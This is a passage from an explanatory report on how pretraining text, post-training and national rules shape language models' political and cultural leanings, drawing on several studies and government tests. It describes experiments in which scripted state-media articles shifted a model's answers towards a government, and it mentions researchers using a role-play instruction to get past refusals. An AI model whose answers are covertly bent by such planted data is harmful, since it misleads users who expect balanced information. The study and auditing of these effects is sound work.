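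After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer was that China was a democratic country, while the copy trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still answered that it was autocratic.

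The leaning from the extra pretraining survived post-training, although the post-training was not designed to remove it. Commercial developers train on far more text and do much more post-training, so the effect on their models could be smaller. But the researchers also found that ChatGPT and Claude models tended to favour governments more when asked in the languages of countries with less press freedom, as one would expect if state media had influenced them too.

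A government can therefore influence a foreign model without supplying its chips or having authority over its developer. Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional. The influence may be greatest in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

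Developers can also change the mix of pretraining text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered its Russian-language pretraining text to reduce state propaganda. They filtered some of it by topic. Russian law suppresses one side of debates on subjects such as gay rights, so they reasoned that the text still available would give a false impression of what Russians think. So even if models get their politics from pretraining, the developer has some choice over what those politics are.

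### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven open-weight models. The three Western models were Mistral 7B from France, and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 4 from the United States. The four Chinese models were Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, 01.AI's Yi 1.5 and GLM 4 from Zhipu (now Z.ai). All fourteen versions ran on the same Nvidia graphics card, so the chip they ran on can't explain any differences between them.

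The researchers wrote 79 scenarios about disputes between two countries and filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, killing the crew. One government blames a navigation error, while the other says the incursion was deliberate. The researchers asked the model to choose which country had acted more justifiably. They used English, French and Chinese versions of the scenarios.

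A model might tend to choose the first answer listed, so the researchers also reversed the order of the countries and averaged the results. They varied which country was the aggressor, and asked separately which had acted *less* justifiably. A model biased towards China should choose China when asked which country acted more justifiably, and the other country when asked which acted less justifiably.

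The main analysis uses only the 31 scenarios that passed this check, with answers flipping as expected, in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. A threshold of 50% would have kept 75 scenarios, and the effects would have been in the same directions.

Bladon and Bent did not count answers. They looked at the probability that the model gave to each option and reported the results as log-odds:

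log-odds = ln(probability of choosing China ÷ probability of choosing the other country)

A score of zero means that the model is equally likely to choose either country. A positive score means it is more likely to choose China, and a negative score means it is more likely to choose the other country. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the score gives the odds of the model choosing China over the other country.

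In English, the Qwen base model scored −0.15, which gives odds of 0.86 to 1. This was too close to even for the researchers to distinguish it from neutrality. The chat model scored +2.91:

*e*^2.91 ≈ 18

The odds of choosing China were therefore about 18 to 1, equivalent to a probability of 95%. The change from the base model to the chat model was 2.91 − (−0.15) = 3.06:

*e*^3.06 ≈ 21

Post-training thus multiplied the odds by about 21. The paper's summary describes an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is the final odds.

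These are the English results for the four Chinese models:

| Model | Base model | Chat model | Change | Chat model's odds of choosing China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 | 18 to 1 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 | 0.5 to 1 |

Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China. All three Western models moved away from it, by between 0.72 and 2.04, so six of the seven shifts matched the developer's region. The exception was Yi, whose chat model favoured the other country by about two to one. Only Qwen ended up with a clear preference for China, which makes it hard to generalise about "Chinese AI" from this study.

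Qwen also favoured China much more strongly against some countries than others. Its score was +4.39 against Japan, or odds of about 80 to 1, but only +0.78 against Indonesia, or about 2 to 1. It favoured China about as much in ordinary disputes over trade or airspace as in disputes over sovereignty and other politically sensitive matters.

The researchers then replaced real countries with invented ones. Qwen gave its highest rating to "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, and its lowest to "Bretherland", which sounds English. Mistral rated Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral. Since these countries don't exist, the models could not have based their ratings on anything the countries had done.

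Mistral's answers depended heavily on the language of the question. In English, its score for France was −1.46, so it chose the other country by about four to one. In French, the score was +0.45, slightly favouring France. But Mistral was the only French model in the study, and its English score is less reliable than most of the others because it gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers.

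An adopter might try to remove such a bias by telling the model to be neutral. Bladon and Bent gave Qwen the instruction "Answer as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved," which reduced its preference but still left a large one. When they asked which country had acted more justifiably, the odds of Qwen choosing the country it favoured fell from about 22 to 1 (a score of +3.09) to about 4 to 1 (+1.37). When they asked which had acted less justifiably, the odds of it choosing the other country fell from about 22 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

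### How far the seven pairs settle the question

Six matches out of seven may sound convincing, but it could easily happen by chance. If each shift were as random as a coin toss, there would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128 possible results. Eight of these have at least six matches, and another eight have at least six mismatches:

16 ÷ 128 = 0.125

A result at least this lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, a probability of 0.125, and scientists usually look for one below 0.05. A second test, which took the size of the shifts into account, gave 0.032. The sample covers only seven developers, so a few more models could change these results.

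Two of the base models are also doubtful. Mistral's base model gave almost no probability to either permitted answer, so the test barely measured its preferences. GLM's behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some post-training. Without these two, four of the five remaining shifts match the developer's region.

A base model may also have leanings that the test doesn't reveal, because it may be continuing the text instead of choosing between the two options. Post-training could then bring out an existing preference instead of creating a new one. Bladon and Bent acknowledge they can't rule this out, although the Qwen base model gave nearly all its probability to the two permitted answers.

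Their own results are weak evidence that pretraining contributes something. All seven base models favoured China slightly more in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. If the direction were random, all seven would shift the same way only about 1.6% of the time. State media in the Chinese pretraining text could explain this, but so could the translations, which Claude wrote in the style of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

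The forced choice may also exaggerate Qwen's bias in ordinary conversation. When Qwen explained its reasoning before answering, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its choices were split almost evenly. But reasoning made the preference stronger in two of the other models.

All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and leading models could behave differently. The scenarios also had to make sense with the countries swapped, which excluded Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, the subjects on which Chinese developers probably have the strongest preferences. The study also cannot show whether any developer wanted these results. Alibaba might have rewarded answers that favoured China, or trained Qwen to be polite and helpful using examples that happened to favour China.

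### Changing one stage at a time

A better way to separate the two explanations is to change one stage of training and keep the other the same. Waight and colleagues changed pretraining. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) changed post-training in *Value Drifts*, using four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families.

They first trained copies of each base model on example answers from either WildChat, a set of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks and answers. They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and used another model to judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

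The two sets of examples produced different opinions from the same base model. After training on WildChat, the average probability that the smaller Llama model would give a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. This probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer hardly rose, but that of a supportive answer rose by 15 points.

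Bhatia and colleagues think training on WildChat made models more neutral because GPT-3.5, whose answers it includes, often avoided taking sides. If so, a developer can copy another company's attitude to immigration just by training on its chatbot's answers.

The next step in post-training usually shows the model pairs of answers and rewards it for producing the kind people prefer. With standard datasets, this changed the models' opinions much less, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express similar values. When the researchers made a dataset in which the two answers clearly disagreed, this step could also change a model's stance. So a developer who wants to shape a model's opinions has at least two opportunities to do so after pretraining.

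These experiments show that either stage can give a model political leanings. Pretraining text seems to better explain the left-leaning views on welfare and the environment that many models share, with post-training making them stronger. Post-training seems to matter more for which country a model favours, though the evidence depends heavily on Qwen. Leanings that a model picks up from its pretraining text by accident are probably easiest to see when the developer has done little to change them.

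### The compute cost of post-training

DeepSeek's account of how it trained V3 shows how cheap post-training could be in 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used this much time on Nvidia's H800 chips:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it could handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
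| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The share for post-training was tiny:

5,000 ÷ 2,788,000 ≈ 0.18%

DeepSeek had 2,048 of these chips. Using all of them, pretraining would take about 54 days and post-training about two and a half hours.

These figures leave out earlier research and experiments, so developing V3 cost more than the table shows. The 5,000 hours cover the post-training that turned V3's base model into a chatbot, but not the training of the R1 model that DeepSeek used to produce reasoning examples for that stage.

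Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model attempts a task many times and receives rewards for doing it well. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, partly because it chose to expand post-training instead of pretraining, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company, which makes software for programmers, used more compute to post-train its programming model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

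Not every developer has gone this far. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about nine days of post-training for its 32-billion-weight model, including repeated runs to find the best settings. Pretraining still took most of the chip-hours.

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone company, probably falls somewhere in between. It spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of the models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). That model uses 42 billion weights at a time and learned from 30 trillion tokens of pretraining text. At six operations per active weight per token, its pretraining took:

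6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

The same method gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3. If Xiaomi paid as much per operation as DeepSeek did, pretraining cost it about $12 million, and reinforcement learning cost about a fifth as much. The estimate is rough because the two companies may have used different chips and paid different prices, but a fifth is far above DeepSeek's 0.18%.

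The share may not keep rising so quickly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that developers could increase this kind of training so much only because they started from a very low base. He estimates that a model typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to improve as much as it would from using 100 times as much compute when answering.

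### Training for ability and training for norms

Most of this extra compute makes models better at difficult tasks. Xiaomi trained MiMo on programming, office work, visual tasks and cybersecurity. The larger model's score on a programming test rose from 58.4 to 72.6 as training continued. Ceron and colleagues left the last stage of OLMo 3's post-training out of their political analysis because its data was mainly mathematics and programming.

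Training for ability takes a lot of compute because the model has to discover methods that work. In each round, Xiaomi gave MiMo 1,568 tasks and let it try each one 16 times, or about 25,000 attempts in all. Attempts averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. Checking the results took another 12.7% of the compute for the larger model.

Teaching a model to decline a question about euthanasia, or to set out both sides, is much easier. The developer already knows what kind of answer it wants and can write examples, and the model can already produce the sentences needed. Bhatia and colleagues limited each answer in their tests to 256 tokens, and about 500 answers of that length would fit into a single attempt at one of MiMo's tasks.

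The two kinds of training can still affect each other. A model that learns to finish office work by any means may become more willing to break rules, even if nobody wanted to change its values. Developers may also need many long exercises to teach a model to follow a norm during complicated tasks. DeepSeek's 5,000 hours are therefore a poor guide to the training needed to make a modern AI agent behave well, though a better guide to the training needed to change how a chatbot answers political questions.

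### What a chip supplier could prevent

A supplier that withheld chips would find it very hard to stop a developer from changing its model's political answers. A developer with 128 chips like DeepSeek's could complete 5,000 chip-hours of training in about 39 hours. The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies applies only above the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. The developer could also rent a few chips from another company, or use old ones.

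Chinese chips can do this kind of work too. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes how researchers post-trained all the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 128 Huawei Ascend chips. They trained it to solve planning and scheduling problems, but they could have used the same equipment to train it on examples of political answers.

The hardware supplier has much more power over pretraining and training for ability. It could use that power to demand that a developer change its model's political answers, but a developer that gave in could change them back with little compute once the threat had passed.

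If a leaning comes mainly from pretraining text, the supplier has more indirect influence, because fewer organisations can pretrain a model than can post-train one. For example, a Kenyan university might want a model that had learned mostly from East African newspapers and books. Without enough chips for pretraining, it would have to start with a foreign base model and the text its developer had selected. The university could still train the model on its own examples of good answers about contraception. But Waight and colleagues' experiment suggests that ordinary post-training can leave some inherited leanings in place, and the university might miss any it had not thought to test for.

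## Do models reflect the politics of the country where they are developed?

Developers can influence a model's politics in both pretraining and post-training. Models from different countries do differ politically, but how much depends on the subject. Chinese models often repeat their government's positions on Taiwan or Xinjiang, but researchers have found no clear difference between Chinese and American models on American disputes about abortion or immigration. Companies in the same country also make models with quite different leanings.

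### How models describe political figures

Asking a chatbot for its political opinions can be misleading, because the answer may change with the wording of the question. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) instead asked a model to describe a political figure, with a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the figure, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its own description of Snowden as neutral.

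They did this for 3,991 people and 19 models from eight countries, using each model in as many of the six official United Nations languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) as it supported. They also labelled each person with political positions, such as support for the European Union, and averaged each model's ratings of everyone with the same label.

Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. Models from Arab countries were less favourable to the same people, and differed most from the rest. When Chinese models answered in Chinese and American models answered in English, the American models gave much higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison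 combines the effects of language and origin, so it exaggerates the effect of origin alone.

Models from the same country also differed clearly. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with inclusion and sustainability. Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were more like Grok, and Meta's were more like Gemini. These groupings don't match the chips the companies used. Google trained Gemini on its own chips, while Meta and xAI trained on Nvidia's.

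Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model was more favourable to those associated with economic strategy and central planning. The two also differed in how much they favoured the United States and Europe over China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that the models differ because Baidu makes its model mainly for Chinese users, while Alibaba wants customers abroad.

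Each model rated its own descriptions, which is a weakness of the method because a model could describe Snowden critically but rate the description as neutral. The researchers also did not investigate which of the developers' decisions caused the differences, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### American political questions

National differences were much harder to find when Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked models about American politics in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*. They tested 19 American, 17 Chinese, five European and two Middle Eastern models with questions from American opinion surveys, such as whether the army should stop people crossing the border illegally. They asked each question ten times and classified the answers on abortion, immigration, the presidential election and the two parties as Democratic, Republican or neutral.

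Their score takes account of both the direction of a model's answers and how consistent they were:

score = (Democratic answers − Republican answers) ÷ all answers × (1 − entropy ÷ 1.58)

Entropy measures how mixed the answers are. It is zero if they are all of one kind and 1.58 if they are evenly split among the three kinds. If a model gave eight Democratic answers and two neutral ones, the first part of the formula would be 0.8 and the entropy would be 0.72:

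0.8 × (1 − 0.72 ÷ 1.58) ≈ 0.44

A score of +1 means a model always gave Democratic answers, and −1 means it always gave Republican ones. The 41 models with usable answers scored between −0.39 and +1.00 and averaged +0.23. Most leaned slightly or clearly towards the Democrats, and none leaned strongly towards the Republicans.

The researchers found no statistically significant link between a model's region and its score. Claude 3 Sonnet and a model from the Shanghai AI Lab both scored +1.00. Google made both Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored +0.80, and Gemma 2 27B, which had the lowest score of all. A Chinese developer has little reason to train its model to take a side on American abortion law, so the model may pick up views common in English text.

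The study covered so few models that it could have missed a real difference between regions. On average, the models gave valid answers to only 66% of the questions. When a model refused, the researchers tried again with an instruction to play a character who ignores the usual rules, and answers obtained this way may not reflect how the model normally behaves. The researchers did find a regional difference on less divisive subjects. Chinese and Middle Eastern models were less likely than American ones to belong to the groups that showed more concern about discrimination or climate change, or that were better at spotting misinformation.

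### Disputed history and ambiguous recipes

A model might still favour its developer's country in international disputes. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, using 109 historical events that each involved two of the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, they gave a model a neutral description and two national views, without saying which country held which view. The model had to choose one view, or say that both were equally correct or both wrong.

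There were 14 events involving the United States and China, and the researchers asked about each one three times. These were the results:

| Model | Developer's country | Chose the American view | Chose the Chinese view | Both equally correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | China | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% |
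| GigaChat-Max | Russia | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% |

Llama's answers were much closer to the Chinese model's than to the other American model's. GigaChat, owned by the Russian bank Sberbank, also chose the American view over the Soviet one 64% of the time. Most of the researchers work at Russian institutions, and one is at Sberbank's AI company, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate GigaChat's preference for American views.

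But these choices may not reflect a stable leaning. When the researchers named the country behind each view, GigaChat chose the American one only 14% of the time, and most often said both were equally correct. The researchers also prepared the competing views, partly with AI models. If the American view was more convincing or closer to the facts, a model could have chosen it without favouring the United States.

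Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, looked for political assumptions in a more ordinary task. They told eight models to translate an English recipe without naming the target language. A request in Ukrainian, for example, might be for a translation into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour". The model had to either pick a language or request clarification. The researchers wrote requests in 17 languages and collected 15,680 responses.

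All eight models tended to answer Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani requests by translating the recipe into Russian. None defaulted to its developer's language. The models differed mainly in how readily they guessed. The four Chinese models matched 35 to 42 language pairs, compared with 25 for GPT-5 and 11 for Claude, which asked for clarification more often. Google's Gemini matched 39, about as many as the Chinese models. When GPT-5 switched languages, its choices were closer to the Chinese models' than to the other American models'.

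The results provide little evidence about which countries the models favour, because a model that takes a Ukrainian speaker's "aggressor" to mean Russia may just be making a sensible guess about the user. The study suggests that developers differ in whether they train a model to ask before making a political assumption, and that these differences correspond only partly to the developers' countries.

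### American tests for Chinese propaganda

The evidence of national influence is much stronger when the questions are about China. In September 2025, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives. The test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*.

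Later that year, CAISI used a larger set of questions to test Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It scored models by the average share of the party's talking points that their answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. But it scored only 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Kenyan pupils who used Kimi in English would come across far fewer of the party's claims than people who used it in Chinese.

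These scores can't be compared directly with those in the DeepSeek report, because CAISI had changed the questions. They are also for models from 2025. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reported on the model's abilities and cost but gave no results for censorship.

CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. It is part of the Department of Commerce, which runs the programme to export American AI. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That interest doesn't make the scores wrong, but CAISI chose the questions and decided which claims to count as propaganda.

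Other organisations have found similar behaviour with different methods. A study in *PNAS Nexus* put more than 100 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models, and the Chinese models were more likely to refuse or give inaccurate answers (reported by Euronews, 2026). Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, asked three Chinese chatbots about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. None of them gave any information about him (*Controlling information in the age of AI*).

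NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots, only one of them Chinese (DeepSeek), on ten false claims that favoured China. Overall, they repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% of the time in Mandarin. Meta's chatbot had the largest gap, repeating them 10% of the time in English and 25% in Mandarin. American models can evidently repeat claims that favour China too, as Waight and colleagues' work on state media would suggest.

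Lin and Sadeghi (2025) reported in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* that five leading Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time in a separate test for NewsGuard. But one of the "false claims" was that Taiwan is part of China, which is a disputed political position, so the test partly measured whether the chatbots shared NewsGuard's view of Taiwan's status.

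### European tests of Chinese and Russian models

European researchers have looked beyond the subjects that China censors at home. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, DeepSeek hides important information and adds Chinese propaganda when people ask about Estonia's security. In one Estonian test, described in Sarah Cook's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* (2026), DeepSeek was asked about the killing of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. It referred vaguely to international concern and added that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". Estonia borders Russia and has good reason to worry about answers like this, but its intelligence service was also trying to persuade people not to use DeepSeek.

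Policy Genome, a non-profit organisation, used European Union funding to test Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and the Russian chatbot Alice. Its founder, Samokhodskyi (2026), describes the test in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*. He asked the chatbots seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian about well-documented facts of Russia's war against Ukraine. DeepSeek was mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers supported the Kremlin's claims or included misleading details. In the Kyiv Independent, Samokhodskyi accuses Alice of spreading Kremlin propaganda, including the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged.

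Seven questions in three languages give only 21 combinations per model, so small differences between models mean little. But Alice's answers about Bucha contrast sharply with GigaChat's preference for American views of the Cold War, even though both chatbots come from large Russian companies. The difference could be due to the questions, since the Russian government probably cares more about the current war than about what a chatbot says about a crisis in 1946.

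Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works to counter foreign influence campaigns, funded the most detailed of the European reports, *Guided Intelligence*. Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that foreign developers had built on Chinese models, and found what they call "information guidance" in all ten companies' models. The term covers refusals and official slogans, as well as answers that emphasise China's achievements and play down criticism.

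They studied the answers closely instead of calculating a score, which let them notice things CAISI's method might miss but also required more judgement. For example, when they asked Kimi's online chatbot to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, it repeatedly suggested a study tour run by two universities, one in Hong Kong and one in Beijing. They treated this as subtle propaganda, partly because both universities had taken part in trips designed to improve Xinjiang's image. But they could not establish a definite link between the Hong Kong university and Xinjiang's government, and Kimi also recommended an international programme each time.

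Cook's evidence about Qwen's hidden instructions is also weaker than it looks. Cook wrote the beginning of the model's private reasoning, including a statement that it needed to remember its training about "what to say about China". The model then produced a list of rules, such as keeping the answer positive and avoiding criticism. Cook presents these as principles that the model followed, but it may have invented some of them because the opening assumed they existed. The stronger evidence is that, according to Cook, the same model produced a rule to be neutral and objective when the subject was the United States, Kenya or Belgium.

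CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "relatively uncensored" in English, but Colville and colleagues found that the downloadable version, also in English, closely followed the Chinese government's line on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. They could both be right, because CAISI averaged the results of a large set of questions, while Colville and colleagues focused on subjects where they expected to find propaganda.

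### Testing American models for American positions

The American and European tests of Chinese models did not check American models for American positions as closely as they checked Chinese models for Chinese positions. CAISI tested GPT-5 for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, but not with the American government. Policy Genome tested four American chatbots for Russian propaganda, and NewsGuard tested American chatbots for Chinese claims. An American model that always repeated the White House's positions could still do very well on all of these tests.

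A comparable test would start with a list of claims by American governments, for example about civilian deaths in drone strikes or the reasons for invading Iraq in 2003. Researchers would ask models about these claims in several languages and count how many they repeated. American models might well score low, since American newspapers have criticised many of the claims at length and developers are free to train on that criticism. But researchers can't infer that from a low score for repeating Chinese propaganda.

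The academic studies provide some evidence about American models. GPT-4o-mini chose the American view over the British and Soviet views 76% of the time and over the Chinese view 81% of the time. Buyl and colleagues found that Western models also had political preferences, and the researchers avoided treating any country's models as the neutral standard. Cook, who is highly critical of Chinese models, recommends regular independent audits of important AI systems wherever they come from.

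### China's rules on what models may say

Chinese law is a major reason why Chinese models avoid certain subjects. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees internet censorship, issued interim rules on generative AI. As Colville and colleagues explain, these require models to uphold "core socialist values". Models must not harm the image of the state or encourage people to overthrow the socialist system. The rules apply to training data as well as answers.

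Before a company can offer a model to the public in China, it has to file documents with the regulator. These include its guidelines for labelling and checking training data, the questions it used to test the model, and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that restrict the model's answers. Officials reportedly test the model themselves.

The regulator does not publish its exact criteria, but in May 2025 a technical committee under its authority published a standard with 31 criteria for a model's answers. Colville and colleagues also describe sample test questions that the committee seems to have written. One question, about using social media to promote democracy in Taiwan, is listed under threats to national unity. A developer could therefore prepare for the official tests by training its model to refuse that question or answer with the government's position.

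A developer has to meet these requirements whether it trains its model on Nvidia or Huawei chips. Chinese governments also supply computing power. Shanghai's city government, for example, offers it to AI start-ups at reduced prices. The city could attach political conditions to the discount, but it has little need to, because start-ups must already follow the national rules if they want to serve the Chinese public.

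The rules may also affect foreign users, since a company that trains one model for both markets will apply some of the same restrictions abroad. But the law doesn't explain why Kimi repeated so many more talking points in Chinese than in English. Moonshot may have concentrated on Chinese because the regulator and most of its users in China would use it, or Kimi may have learned the claims from Chinese text.

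### American rules and company policies

The United States has no similar system for approving the political content of chatbots. On 23 July 2025, the day he signed the order on AI exports, President Trump also signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are politically neutral and truthful when people ask for facts or analysis. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

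The order applies to what the government buys, so a company can still sell a model with strong political opinions to everyone else. It could also make a separate version for federal agencies. But federal contracts are valuable, and a company might prefer to change its main model instead of maintaining two.

The order's idea of neutrality is itself political. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma", and many Americans would reject that description. Buyl and colleagues argue that neutrality has no agreed definition, which makes it easy for governments to abuse rules that require it. They would prefer that governments make developers disclose the decisions that affect a model's politics and prevent a few models from dominating the market.

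Some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both companies want their models to give balanced information on controversial political questions and not to push a political agenda. But each company still decides which questions are controversial. For example, it might train a model to present both sides of the abortion debate but to say plainly that slavery was wrong.

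These documents make it easier to hold a company to its word, but they describe how the company wants its model to behave, which may differ from how it does behave. Anthropic had already published a constitution in 2023, but Claude 3 Sonnet still gave consistently Democratic answers when Peng and colleagues made it choose.

### Different models under the same law

Models developed under China's rules can differ greatly, even when they come from the same company. Colville and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 could discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, though it followed the party's line on Tibet. The newer Qwen 3 refused questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered. In English, it also aggressively defended China's actions in Xinjiang, but in Thai and Hindi it cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

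DeepSeek's models differed even more. Colville and colleagues found almost no information guidance in R1-Zero but some of the highest levels in R1-0528. DeepSeek developed both from V3, but trained R1-Zero, a research model, using reinforcement learning without first giving it examples of good answers. The contrast suggests that later training added much of the censorship. Developers outside China can also change this behaviour. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model distilled from a DeepSeek model that acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, although the original denied the evidence for it.

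A company can also offer different versions of one model to different users. The downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking gave propaganda-style answers about Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. On Moonshot's international website, where the model could search the internet, it gave balanced answers to some of the same questions and cited sources such as Human Rights Watch. For other questions, it began an answer using foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. A filter for "illegal and harmful information", which Moonshot registered with the Chinese regulator in 2024, may have interrupted these answers.

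## Do the leading models share one cultural outlook?

Chinese and American models give different answers about Taiwan, but they may give similar ones about divorce, religion or how far children should obey their parents. If so, a country could switch from an American model to a Chinese one without changing much of what its people hear about everyday life. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving models the surveys that social scientists use to compare countries.

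### Placing a model among countries

The World Values Survey asks people around the world the same questions, such as how important God is in their lives. A researcher can put these questions to a model and calculate how far its answers are from each country's average. Here is an invented example with two questions, both answered on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | How justifiable is divorce? | How important is God? | Distance from the model |
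|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 3 | |
| Country A | 8 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Country B | 5 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Country C | 2 | 9 | 9.2 |

To get the distance, the researcher squares the difference on each question, adds the squares and takes the square root. For Country B:

√((9 − 5)² + (3 − 8)²) = √41 ≈ 6.4

The model is closest to Country A, but this method always produces a nearest country, even for a model that resembles none of the countries. If the model had answered 10 to both questions, its nearest country would have been Country B, at a distance of 5.4.

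In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used a standard technique to turn the answers to ten questions into two scores. One score runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as gender equality and tolerance of minorities. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The two scores give each country a position on a map.

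Tao and colleagues added five OpenAI models to a cultural map of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10. All five models resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) reports similar findings from two other early studies. Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that models represented some countries' opinions poorly even when told which country to represent. Naous and colleagues (2024), who did not use a survey, swapped Arab and Western items into the same sentences and found that models, including some built only for Arabic, favoured the Western items even in Arabic.

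### Newer models from more countries

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated Tao and colleagues' test with 12 models, most of them small. They could place ten on the map, and all ten were on the self-expression side. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer's country | Survival (−) to self-expression (+) | Traditional (−) to secular (+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
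| Mistral 7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi 6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

Two of the Chinese models were therefore closer to GPT-4o than Claude was. On the second score, six of the ten models were on the secular side and four on the traditional side. So the models leaned the same way on tolerance and personal freedom, but not on religion and tradition.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used a different survey, which measures six traits such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. It compared eight models with six countries: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Five of the eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and both DeepSeek models, were closest to the United States. The DeepSeek models were also farthest from China.

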